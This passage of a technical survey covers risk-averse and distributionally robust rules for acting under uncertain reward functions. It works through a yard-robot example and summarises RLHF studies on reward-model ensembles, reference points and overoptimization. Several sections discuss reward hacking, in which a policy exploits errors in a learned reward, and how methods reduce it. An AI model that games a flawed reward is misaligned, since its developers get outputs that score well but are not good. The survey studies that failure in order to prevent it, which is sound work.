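$$\lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}$$

Conversely, the adversary can choose any distribution within these bounds, because subtracting $\lambda p$ and rescaling leaves a distribution that respects the cap. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.3$, the adversary can multiply a candidate's probability by anything from 0.3 to 7.3.

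Hahami and colleagues showed that penalizing the adversary by $\tau$ times the KL divergence gives the soft minimum. A designer can instead cap the divergence at $\kappa$. The worst case is then the maximum of $S_\tau(\pi)-\tau\kappa$ over all temperatures $\tau$, so the temperature depends on the policy.

Only the flower bed's probability matters in the yard, so a fixed ambiguity set amounts to an upper limit on that probability. The robot takes the middle route if the limit is between 11.8% and 18.75%, which corresponds to the following settings:

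| What the adversary can do | Resulting rule | Settings that select the middle route |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each probability by at most 1/(1−α) | CVaR | Tail fraction from 53% to 85% |
| Put a share ε anywhere on the list | (1−ε)·mean + ε·minimum | ε from 2.0% to 9.7% |
| Redistribute a share 1−λ under the CVaR cap | Mixture of mean and CVaR | λ from 0.903 to 0.980, at α = 0.9 |
| Choose any distribution with a KL divergence of at most κ | Largest value of S − τκ over τ | κ from 0.0016 to 0.035 |
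| Pay τ per unit of KL divergence | Soft minimum | τ from about 12 to 182 |

The soft minimum is the only rule in the table without a fixed ambiguity set. Its adversary moves further from the posterior when the possible rewards differ more, so doubling every reward can change the robot's route. Every rule with a fixed set is coherent. Conversely, Artzner and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of cases, every coherent rule takes the worst expected reward over some set of distributions. Value at risk is not coherent, so no ambiguity set produces it.

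### Two early tests on language models

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, trained a language model on a weighted sum of a nominal reward and the lowest reward in an ensemble. The ensemble consists of five output heads on a shared network. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. This resembles the rule with a freely movable share $\varepsilon$, except that it uses the most confident head's mean instead of the average. The best weights on the nominal reward were 0.4 and 0.6, so the lowest reward received about half of the total weight.

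They started from Llama 3 8B and compared their models' average accuracy on standard benchmarks with that of a model given ordinary training on the nominal reward alone. After 200 training steps, the models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 were ahead by 0.99 and 1.40 percentage points. After 800 steps, their leads had grown to 2.42 and 2.03 points, partly because ordinary training had begun to make the model worse at some tasks. Models trained on the average of the five heads also tended to get worse late in training.

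Some of this benefit may come from slower learning rather than better hedging. The lowest of several scores varies less than any one of them. For five independent scores with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest has a standard deviation of about 0.67. As an extreme test, Yan and colleagues replaced the rewards with random numbers. Training on a single random reward did the most damage, training on the lowest of several did less, and training on a constant reward did the least. Taking the minimum can therefore limit the damage even when the ensemble contains no information about which responses are risky.

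Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used a continuous region of reward functions instead of a short list. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $e(x,y)$, called an embedding, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Zhang and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed and treat the weights $\phi$ as uncertain. The adversary can choose any weights in an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\phi$:

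$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M\,(\phi-\hat\phi)\le b^2$$

The matrix $M$ adds up the embeddings in the preference data, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in others. The agent maximizes the worst-case difference between its own average reward and that of a set of reference responses. If $g$ is the difference between the two average embeddings, this worst case is

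$$\hat\phi^\top g-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

The rule penalizes the policy only where it differs from the reference responses in ways that the preference data do not cover. The adversary must also choose one set of weights for the whole policy. Penalizing each response separately would let it choose different weights for each one, as the per-step minimum does in Lavaland. Zhang and colleagues prove that their rule is less conservative than that.

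They trained Llama 7B models on dialogue and on summarizing online posts. GPT-4 and human judges then compared the outputs. The table shows how often the adversarial method won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a standard training algorithm.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
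| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Variance penalty from three reward models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, applied to each response | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Adversarial method without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

The second row is the best test of the adversary because both methods used reference responses. The advantage on summaries is much smaller in that row than against ordinary PPO, so a good part of the improvement came from having good summaries to compare with.

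### Reward functions that the posterior left out

As with Armstrong's missing variables, reweighting the candidate reward functions cannot help if none of them penalizes driving over the soil. The adversary must be able to move probability to reward functions outside that set.

A Wasserstein set allows this by limiting how far probability moves on average. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Here, the distance between two reward functions is some norm of their difference. The adversary can move a little probability a long way, to a reward function with a huge penalty for the soil, or move all of it a short way.

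For an agent that maximizes expected return, both moves have the same effect. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, show that the worst case within a radius $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho(\pi,R)]-\theta\,\lVert u_\pi\rVert_*$$

where $u_\pi$ is the policy's list of visit counts and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures distance. The dual norm is the most that a change of size 1 in the reward function can alter the return. Moving the whole distribution by $\theta$ in the most harmful direction achieves the bound, and no other move within the radius can do more damage.

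The choice of norm matters. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the penalty is $\theta$ times the Euclidean length of the list of visit counts and does not depend on what people have demonstrated. Suppose the shortcut visits nine cells once each and the detour visits sixteen. Ignoring discounting, the penalties are $3\theta$ and $4\theta$, so more caution makes the shortcut look better, even though it crosses soil that nobody has driven over.

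Measuring distance in units of the posterior's uncertainty avoids this problem. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rewards, the appropriate norm makes the penalty $\theta\sqrt{u_\pi^\top\Sigma\,u_\pi}$, which is $\theta$ standard deviations of the return. The penalty is large for routes over unfamiliar ground. But $\Sigma$ comes from the same posterior that the designer distrusts, so if the posterior is overconfident about the soil, the set will be too narrow there.

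Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define their set without a posterior. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of $c$ with the written reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. (They call the correlation $r$.) If both rewards are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, a new policy's worst-case return is

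$$c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the new policy's average written reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how far its visits differ from those of the reference policy. With $c=0.7$ and $m=1$, the worst case is an improvement of 0.19 if $\chi^2=1.5$ but a loss of 0.54 if $\chi^2=4$. The correlation does not limit the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst case for a new policy that goes there is unboundedly bad.

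Their method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method based on the same correlation. This held in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in language-model training, where it also beat a reward-model ensemble. The comparison favours their method because it maximizes worst-case return. A more independent test scored traffic and pandemic policies under 1,000 sampled reward functions built from features of the true reward, some of which were absent in training. The robust policies had higher and steadier average returns over a wide range of correlations.

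### Hedging against regret instead of low returns

An agent that guards against low returns may give up good options for protection it does not need. If every option is bad under some distribution, that distribution is little help in choosing between them. An agent can instead minimize its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its own expected return and the best expected return available under the same distribution.

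The two approaches can lead to different routes in the yard. When the flower bed's probability lies between 5% and 15%, the middle route has the highest worst-case return, as before. But it can be up to 2.3 points worse than the best route (at 5%), while the shortcut is at most 1.1 points worse (at 15%). A robot that minimizes worst-case regret over these three routes therefore takes the shortcut.

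Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around a single learned reward model. Since expected return depends only on the mean reward, they can replace every distribution in the ball with its mean. The set then reduces to all lists of scores within a distance $\delta$ of the learned scores, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes over all responses to a prompt.

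The adversary does best by spending its whole budget on raising the score of one response. If it raises response $k$ by $\delta$, the best policy gains $\delta$ but the agent gains only $\delta\pi_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the probability that it produces that response. With learned scores $\hat r_i$, the worst-case regret is therefore

$$\max_k\big(\hat r_k+\delta(1-\pi_k)\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

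Suppose three answers have scores of 10, 8 and 3, and $\delta=5$. Always giving the top answer has a worst-case regret of 3, because the adversary can raise the runner-up's score to 13. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives the top answer 70% of the time and the runner-up 30%, which lowers the worst-case regret to 2.1. The policy that maximizes the worst-case return gives each of these two answers half the time, so its average score is 9 instead of 9.4. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the responses correctly, the regret-minimizing policy never has a lower true value than the policy that maximizes the worst-case return.

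A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm works with a sampled group. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The new method makes these changes:

- It replaces the maximum over all responses with a smooth version and estimates it from the sampled responses, correcting for how likely the model was to produce each one.
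- It adds a bonus to each sampled response's score. The bonus comes from the gradient of the smooth maximum and mostly supports responses that score highly but that the model rarely gives.
- It increases $\delta$ as the model moves away from its starting point, where the reward model is less reliable.

The bonus protects by spreading probability over several good responses, since the bonus for any one of them shrinks as the model gives it more often. Unlike a penalty on uncertain responses, it can further favor an unusual response that the reward model overrates.

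Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and used a larger reward model as the judge. For each method, the table shows the largest improvement in the judge's score, averaged over five training runs, and the improvement in the training reward model's score at the same point.

| Method | Judge | Training reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with smooth bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 |
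| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, with bonus for one response only | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case return | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Guarding against low returns did worse than using no robust method. But the simpler regret method also did worse than GRPO, so the result depends on the details of the bonus and on how $\delta$ grows. Wang and colleagues never trained on the judge's scores, but they used a stronger reward model to choose the initial $\delta$ and other settings. A developer without a better reward model could not do this.

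### Wrong rewards and shifted data

Many methods called "distributionally robust" assume that the training signal is right and guard instead against a change in the prompts or in the people who supply preferences. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, try to keep a model solving problems when their wording, format or language changes. They divide each response into short passages, and the adversary gives more weight to passages with a high training loss. Compared with the same training without an adversary, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 2.7 points higher on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

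One version of their method uses the same exponential weights as the soft minimum, but applies them to parts of responses instead of reward functions. If a reward model overrates long answers to every prompt, giving some parts more weight will not reveal the error, because the adversary cannot change the scores.

Robustness to noisy data can still help while the agent is learning its reward function. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) places a Wasserstein ball around noisy observations and looks for utility functions that explain every dataset in the ball reasonably well. This makes the estimate more reliable, but an agent that treats it as certain has no protection against the remaining error.

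### Is the size of the set just another risk level?

One objection is that nobody knows how large the ambiguity set should be, so a designer has only replaced one arbitrary number with another. The correspondences support this, since choosing the cap on the adversary is the same as choosing the tail fraction of CVaR. Ruan and colleagues prove a similar result for percentiles. If the rewards at the centre of a Wasserstein set are normally distributed and distance is measured in units of their uncertainty, a robust percentile rule is an ordinary percentile rule at a stricter level, so they adjusted only the level in their experiments.

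Their formula also shows how sensitive a percentile is to errors in the posterior. Moving the distribution by an average of only 0.017 standard deviations turns a 95% rule into a 99% rule. For the risky route in the earlier percentile example, this shift averages 0.05 points but lowers the score by about 2 points. A small budget has this large an effect because the adversary moves only the returns just above the cutoff.

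Liu and colleagues state that no principled method exists for choosing the correlation that defines their set. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks. A later section discusses ways to calibrate such settings.

However, evidence can support or undermine a limit on the posterior's error, but not a tail fraction chosen for its caution. Suppose the robot's owner thinks the prior odds of a flower bed could be too low by a factor of two. Correcting that would double the posterior odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and raise the probability to 18.2%, so the robot should take the middle route. If the prior odds could be too low by a factor of three, the probability rises to 25% and the robot should take the detour. The owner can check which factor is reasonable by looking at how often bare soil in other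 yards turned out to be newly sown.

The two interpretations also imply different behaviour as evidence accumulates. A designer who dislikes bad outcomes has no reason to change the tail fraction when the robot sees more demonstrations, but one who worries about errors in the posterior should shrink the set, which moves the rule toward the plain average. However, a single radius that shrinks with the amount of data would make the robot overconfident where it has no evidence, since a thousand more demonstrations on the paving would reveal nothing about the soil. Zhang and colleagues' ellipsoid avoids this because new comparisons narrow it only in the directions they cover.

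## What counts as zero: reference points and scales

The yard example assumes that all ten reward functions use the same scale and the same zero. The evidence behind a posterior rarely justifies this assumption, yet every risk-averse rule depends on it. Suppose a designer adds 50 to every return under the tenth candidate, where the soil is a flower bed:

| Route | Return under each of the nine | Return under the tenth | Mean | Minimum |
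|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle route | 6 | 40 | 9.4 | 6 |
| Detour | 3 | 53 | 8 | 3 |

Under the tenth candidate, the detour is still 43 points better than the shortcut and 13 better than the middle route. Every mean has risen by 5, so a robot that maximizes the mean still takes the shortcut. But a robot that maximizes the minimum switches from the detour to the shortcut and drives over the flower bed. CVaR and the soft minimum now select the shortcut at every setting, as does the percentile rule at $\alpha=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.95$. If the designer had added an amount between 13 and 46, maximizing the minimum would have selected the middle route, so any of the three routes can be the most cautious choice, depending on the constant.

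In general, let $c_i$ be the constant that the designer adds under candidate $i$. The mean becomes

$$\sum_i p_i(\rho_i+c_i)=\sum_i p_i\rho_i+\sum_i p_i c_i$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so the ranking does not change. The minimum, however, becomes $\min_i(\rho_i+c_i)$, so the constants help determine which candidate is lowest. In the soft minimum, adding $c_i$ has the same effect as multiplying the candidate's probability by $e^{-c_i/\tau}$. At $\tau=10$, adding 50 is equivalent to dividing the odds of a flower bed by about 148, so an arbitrary constant can outweigh a great deal of evidence.

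The evidence itself usually cannot settle the constants. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, and in the usual likelihood for demonstrations, a constant added to the value of every action cancels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a similar result for inverse reward design: shifting all features by a fixed amount in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. (A constant added at every time step is different if runs vary in length, because it makes long runs more or less attractive.)

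### A change of scale affects the mean too

Multiplying one candidate's returns by a positive number also leaves its ranking of the policies unchanged, but it can change which policy has the highest mean. If the designer doubles the returns under the tenth candidate, the means are 1 for the shortcut, 3.4 for the middle route and 3.3 for the detour. The robot then takes the middle route, as it would if the probability of a flower bed had risen from 10% to 18.2%. If the designer multiplies those returns by ten instead, the detour has the highest mean.

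Comparisons contain some information about scale. In the Bradley–Terry model with $c=1$, doubling a gap of two points raises the predicted chance of choosing the better option from 0.88 to 0.98. But that information reflects how consistently people choose, which can differ from how much is at stake, as the example of ten and eleven euros showed.

Brown and colleagues fix the scale by convention, rescaling each sampled list of feature weights to a Euclidean length of 1. They can do this because rescaling does not change the best policy under that reward function. It stops a candidate reward function from dominating because its numbers are large, but it also limits the penalty a candidate can assign to a disaster. Suppose one candidate gives −1 for each step and −50 for each cell of soil, while another gives −1 for each step and nothing for soil. After rescaling, the first gives about −0.02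 and −1, and the second is unchanged. The penalty for crossing a cell of soil under the first candidate is now about the same as the penalty for one extra step under the second. The result also depends on units, because measuring distance in centimeters instead of meters changes the relative size of the weights before rescaling.

### Three reference points in Lavaland

A designer can remove the arbitrary constants by choosing a reference point and subtracting its return under each candidate reward function, so that the reference point always scores zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify this by noting that "rewards are not absolute, they are relative", but they also show how much the choice of reference point matters. If an agent maximizes the minimum score and the reference point is one of its options, it will prefer another option only if that option is better than the reference point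 under every sampled reward function.

The table shows the lowest score of each route in the yard for four reference points:

| Reference point | Shortcut | Middle route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | −4 | −7 | Shortcut |
| Middle route | −30 | 0 | −3 | Middle route |
| Detour | −43 | −13 | 0 | Detour |
| Best route under each candidate | −43 | −13 | −7 | Detour |

In each of the first three rows, the robot takes whichever route the designer used as the reference.

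For their Lavaland robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. With the initial state as the reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain about the rewards. With the average features from training, it tries to reproduce the kind of behavior that the written reward function led to there. The remaining option compares a trajectory with all the others by subtracting

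$$c_i=\log\int \exp\big(w_i^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi$$

from its score under sample $w_i$. The best trajectories dominate this integral, so $c_i$ is roughly a soft version of the highest score attainable under that sample. For the three routes in the yard, replacing the integral with a sum gives $c=10.02$ under the nine ordinary candidates and 3.00 under the tenth, almost the same as the best returns of 10 and 3.

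The average training features worked best in the researchers' preliminary comparison, and the differences were substantial. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. The test maps contained lava, but the robot could usually still find a route like those in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In a building with no familiar floor, for example, the training average would describe a route that the robot cannot take.

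### Low returns or a poor comparison with the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues give their method, BROIL, two objectives. The absolute version applies the mixture of mean and CVaR to the policy's return. The baseline-regret version applies it to the policy's advantage over the demonstrator:

$$\psi(\pi,R)=\rho(\pi,R)-\rho(\pi_E,R)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. When there are only a few demonstrations, the method estimates $\rho(\pi_E,R)$ by multiplying the candidate's feature weights by the average feature totals in the demonstrations. Although $\psi$ is called "regret", higher values are better.

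In the grid of red and white cells, only the baseline-regret version avoided red completely at $\lambda=0$. As $\lambda$ increased, it took more shortcuts through red cells. At $\lambda=1$ the two versions are identical, because the demonstrator's average return is a constant that does not affect the choice.

As a simplified example of the difference, suppose a direct path crosses one red and two white cells, a longer path crosses six white cells, and the demonstrator crossed five white cells from a different starting point.

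| Candidate | Direct path | Longer path | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White −1, red −2 | −4 | −6 | −5 |
| White 0, red −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The direct path has the better absolute minimum, −5 against −6, because the longer path has a low return if white cells carry a penalty. After subtracting the demonstrator's return, the minimum is still −5 for the direct path but rises to −1 for the longer one. The demonstrator also walked on white cells, so the subtraction cancels most of the possible penalty for white cells but leaves the possible penalty for red ones.

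Brown and colleagues found that the absolute version had steadier returns across the posterior, while the baseline-regret version had better worst cases relative to the demonstrator. Each did better by its own measure, so the results do not show that either objective is generally better. If white cells did reduce the reward, a long walk around the red ones would be a real loss, even though the demonstrator had made a similar walk.

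### A free constant for every prompt

With language models, the problem recurs for every prompt. A person's choice between two responses to prompt $x$ depends only on the difference in their scores, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all responses to that prompt doesn't change how well a reward model fits the data. Models in an ensemble can end up with different constants. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and the median over such an ensemble are "meaningless".

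For example, suppose one reward model gives two responses 6 and 2, while another gives them 3 and 5. The minima are 3 and 2, so the first response wins. If the second model's scores for this prompt were all 10 points lower, the minima would be −7 and −5, and the second response would win. The second model would then determine the ranking because its scores are the lowest, although the difference between its two scores has not changed. A variance penalty has the same fault, because the shift raises the variance across the two models from 2.25 for both responses to 42.25 for the first and 12.25 for the second.

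Banerjee and colleagues measured how large these offsets can be. They trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and compared the scores the models gave to pairs of accepted and rejected responses, on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the average variance across the ten models. Its last column estimates how much of the variance comes from a shared offset, assuming the remaining errors on the two responses are independent and equally large.

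| Dataset | Variance of the accepted response's score | Variance of the score difference | Estimated share from offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% |

If the models had independent errors and no shared offsets, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of a single score. On reasoning it was about one fiftieth that of a single score, so a developer who looked only at the raw scores would see strong disagreement among models that almost completely agree on how much better one response is than the other. On ordinary chat, more of the disagreement is about the responses themselves.

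The offsets also affect the practical version of the covariance-weighted method if its variances come from raw scores. With the full covariance matrix, a shared offset cancels from $d^\top\Sigma d$ because changes in the probabilities of responses to a prompt sum to zero. The practical version uses a separate variance for each response and ignores correlations, so the offset remains. Suppose two responses have variances of 0.1 and 0.4 before an offset with variance 4.6 is added. The first response should get four times the weight of the second, but with total variances of 4.7 and 5.0 it gets only 1.06 times the weight.

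### Centering and what it removes

Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem during training by adding a small penalty to the loss for each pair of responses:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that people preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected. The penalty pulls the average score of each pair toward zero but does not limit the difference between the two scores. In effect, the reference point is a typical response from the preference data. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty for a reward model that grades mathematical reasoning, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a related term to stop the parts of an ensemble from drifting apart. Models that learn from ratings of individual responses do not need this correction, because the ratings already set the zero.

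Another method subtracts the score of a chosen reference response. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train on

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. It rises almost linearly below the reference score and flattens out above it. For harmlessness, the reference was variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's responses.

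Their tests on helpfulness separated the effects of centering and curvature. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, because ordinary training maximizes an average, and subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which policy maximizes it. Applying the log-sigmoid without centering made the results worse. Doing both improved on the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. This experiment used a single reward model, but the same reasoning applies to a soft minimum over several, because the results of a curved rule depend on where zero is set, so zero needs to correspond to a meaningful reference point.

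The reference score also affects how the method balances objectives. Lowering the reference for harmlessness makes a response count as harmless enough sooner, so training concentrates on helpfulness. Changing a reference point therefore changes the trade-off between objectives, even if their weights stay the same.

RVPO standardizes the scores on its grading criteria. Standardizing centers the scores and also divides them by their spread, which hides how much is at stake. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that rescaling the reward also changes its balance with the KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, unless the developer rescales the penalty too.

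Centering can also discard useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest reward-model scores and checked how helpful people had rated them on a scale from 0 to 4. With raw scores from six reward models, the selected sets had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score on separate reference responses kept every ranking within a prompt, but it shifted the selection away from prompts with good responses and lowered the selected set's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

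The largest loss was for a model that had learned only from comparisons, so its offsets contained useful information even though its training objective did not require any. Offsets can therefore help a developer select data across prompts, although they can also interfere with measuring disagreement between models. A developer could handle both cases by centering each model's scores separately, applying the risk-averse rule, and then adding the ensemble's average offset back to the scores of all responses to the prompt. Adding it back does not change the ranking within the prompt.

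Ratings can also supply the missing information directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the rating differences between its responses. For the larger of two models, this raised the average rating of the selected set by 0.12 points compared with training on the differences alone, but accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1% to 75.3%.

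### What each reference point assumes

Scoring inaction as zero under every candidate reward function assumes that inaction is equally good under all of them. Suppose a medical robot is unsure whether a patient needs urgent treatment. If doing nothing always scores zero, the harm from leaving the patient untreated appears only as a large gain from treating. A robot that maximizes the minimum would ignore that gain if treatment were slightly harmful under some other candidate. The assumption is safer for a robot that can wait and ask than for a car on a motorway, where stopping can cause an accident.

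Using the demonstrator as the reference makes sense when the demonstrator is competent and faced a similar task. Penalties that the demonstrator also incurred largely cancel, so the agent is cautious mainly about unfamiliar behavior. But the agent then has less reason to avoid harm that the demonstrator also caused. If the demonstrator regularly drove over flower beds, a robot that did the same would score zero even under a candidate reward function that heavily penalized driving over them.

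For a language model, the reference is often its starting policy or a set of existing responses. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) explain in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* why worst-case planning from comparisons needs such a reference. Their agent considers every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Comparisons constrain only the differences between rewards, so the uncertainty about a single trajectory's reward has no meaning by itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of a reference distribution, and recommend using one of the distributions that supplied the compared trajectories.

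This reference point can affect which responses the model learns to give. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) start with an adversary that chooses a reward function to make the policy look bad relative to a baseline. They show that the resulting method combines ordinary preference training with imitation of the baseline's responses. In their example, people have preferred response A to response B, and nobody has judged response C. Preference training alone only requires the policy to avoid B, so the policy could still give C half the time. Imitating A prevents this, but it would also reinforce any faults in A.

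The quality of the reference matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method produced larger gains on summaries than on dialogue, which they attribute to better reference responses for summaries, since those in the dialogue data varied in quality. Their theory requires the references to have a positive true reward on average, which presupposes a meaningful zero. For a developer who mainly wants to avoid making an existing model worse, the current policy is a sensible reference, and Banerjee and colleagues define risk relative to it. This choice gives no protection against harm that the current policy already does.

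Comparing a policy with the best one under each candidate avoids favoring any existing behavior. But it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate, and it makes the choice depend on which options are available. In the yard, the robot takes the detour under this reference point. Suppose it gains a fourth route that returns 20 under the nine ordinary candidates and −100 under the tenth. The lowest scores are now −43 for the shortcut, −14 for the middle route, −17 for the detour and −103 for the new route. Adding the new route makes the robot switch from the detour to the middle route, even though it would never take the new route itself.

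None of these choices fixes the scale. To fix both the zero and the scale, a designer needs two outcomes that each have the same value under every candidate. In the yard, these could be "the parcel never arrives", worth 0, and "the parcel arrives by the detour", worth 3, provided that neither value depends on whether the soil is a flower bed. The −40 for the shortcut then means that the loss from taking it instead of the detour is about 14 times the value of delivery by the detour. The owner can judge whether that ratio is right, which is impossible while the zero and the scale are arbitrary.

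## Whether the candidate reward functions include the truth

Even with a sensible zero and scale, a risk-averse rule can only use the candidate reward functions it has. The robot in the yard avoids the soil because one candidate in ten penalizes driving over it. If no candidate penalizes a harm, being cautious over the candidates does not prevent it, so Demski's worry about averaging slightly wrong objectives applies to cautious rules too.

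### Three ways to miss the flower bed

Suppose none of the ten candidates has a feature for soil. As with Armstrong's missing variables, no rule over these samples can help, because the shortcut returns 10 under all of them and every rule therefore scores it 10.

An error that all the candidates share is harder to notice, because they may still disagree about other things. Suppose every candidate overrates the shortcut by 45 points, so that it returns 55 under nine of them and 5 under the tenth. Its minimum is now higher than the detour's 3, so the robot takes the shortcut under every rule. Because all these rules have the translation property, a shared error changes the shortcut's score by the full amount of the error.

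A risk-averse rule over the same samples can, however, compensate for wrong probabilities. If the flower-bed candidate has a probability of 1% when it should have 10%, the mean selects the shortcut by a wide margin. CVaR over the worst 5% in effect multiplies that probability by 20 and selects the detour, as does the minimum. But the candidate must be among the samples, and five independent samples would miss a 1% candidate 95% of the time. More samples would make a miss less likely, but they would not correct a missing feature or a shared error.

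### Why averaging helps, and where it stops

Ensembles of reward models provide most of the evidence on these failures. We can write model $m$'s score for a response $y$ as

$$r_m(y)=r^*(y)+b(y)+e_m(y)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ is the error that all the models share and $e_m$ is the model's own error. Disagreement within the ensemble reflects only $e_m$.

Optimization tends to select responses whose scores are inflated by either kind of error. Best-of-$n$ sampling, for example, generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 64 responses are equally good and that each model's own errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score from a single model is then too high by about 2.3 on average. Averaging five models, which involves no risk aversion, reduces this to about 1.0. Adding more models does not change the shared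 error.

The minimum of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. If the models disagree equally about every response, taking the minimum lowers all the scores by the same amount on average, so it does not favor any response. The minimum is also about one and a half times as noisy as the mean. A cautious rule can improve on averaging only where the models disagree more about bad responses than about good ones.

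In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for trained language models. As an ensemble of independently drawn reward models grows, the optimal policy for their average score approaches the optimal policy for $r^*+b$, and the gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the ensemble's size. If $b$ is zero, the policy being approached is the best one for the true reward, but otherwise a larger ensemble only brings the developer closer to the wrong policy.

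Their analysis also explains why small shared errors matter more under strong optimization. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has the optimal solution

$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Overrating one response by a single point therefore multiplies its odds against the others by $e^{1/\beta}$. This is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$.

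### An early success with synthetic preferences

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was among the first systematic tests of ensembles for language models. The researchers studied cases where a learned reward keeps rising during training while the true reward starts to fall. As the true reward, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which labeled pairs of responses. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, mostly with 44 million parameters each. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

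"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared a single reward model with three ensemble rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-$n$ sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules improved the final true reward over the single model's, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when some labels were flipped. With flipped labels, optimizing the mean eventually led to overoptimization, but optimizing the minimum or the variance-penalized mean did not.

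Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it by themselves. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty's weight had to be 0.2, which limited improvement considerably. With flipped labels, training on the mean increased the variance across the ensemble by a factor of about 2.5, compared with an increase of only about 20% when training with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward responses that only some of the models overrated.

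This design favored ensembles because the label errors were random. All five models were trained on the same flipped labels, but random flips do not favor any particular kind of response. Human preferences can favor one kind, such as longer responses, and every model trained on them may learn to exaggerate that preference.

### Errors that every member shared

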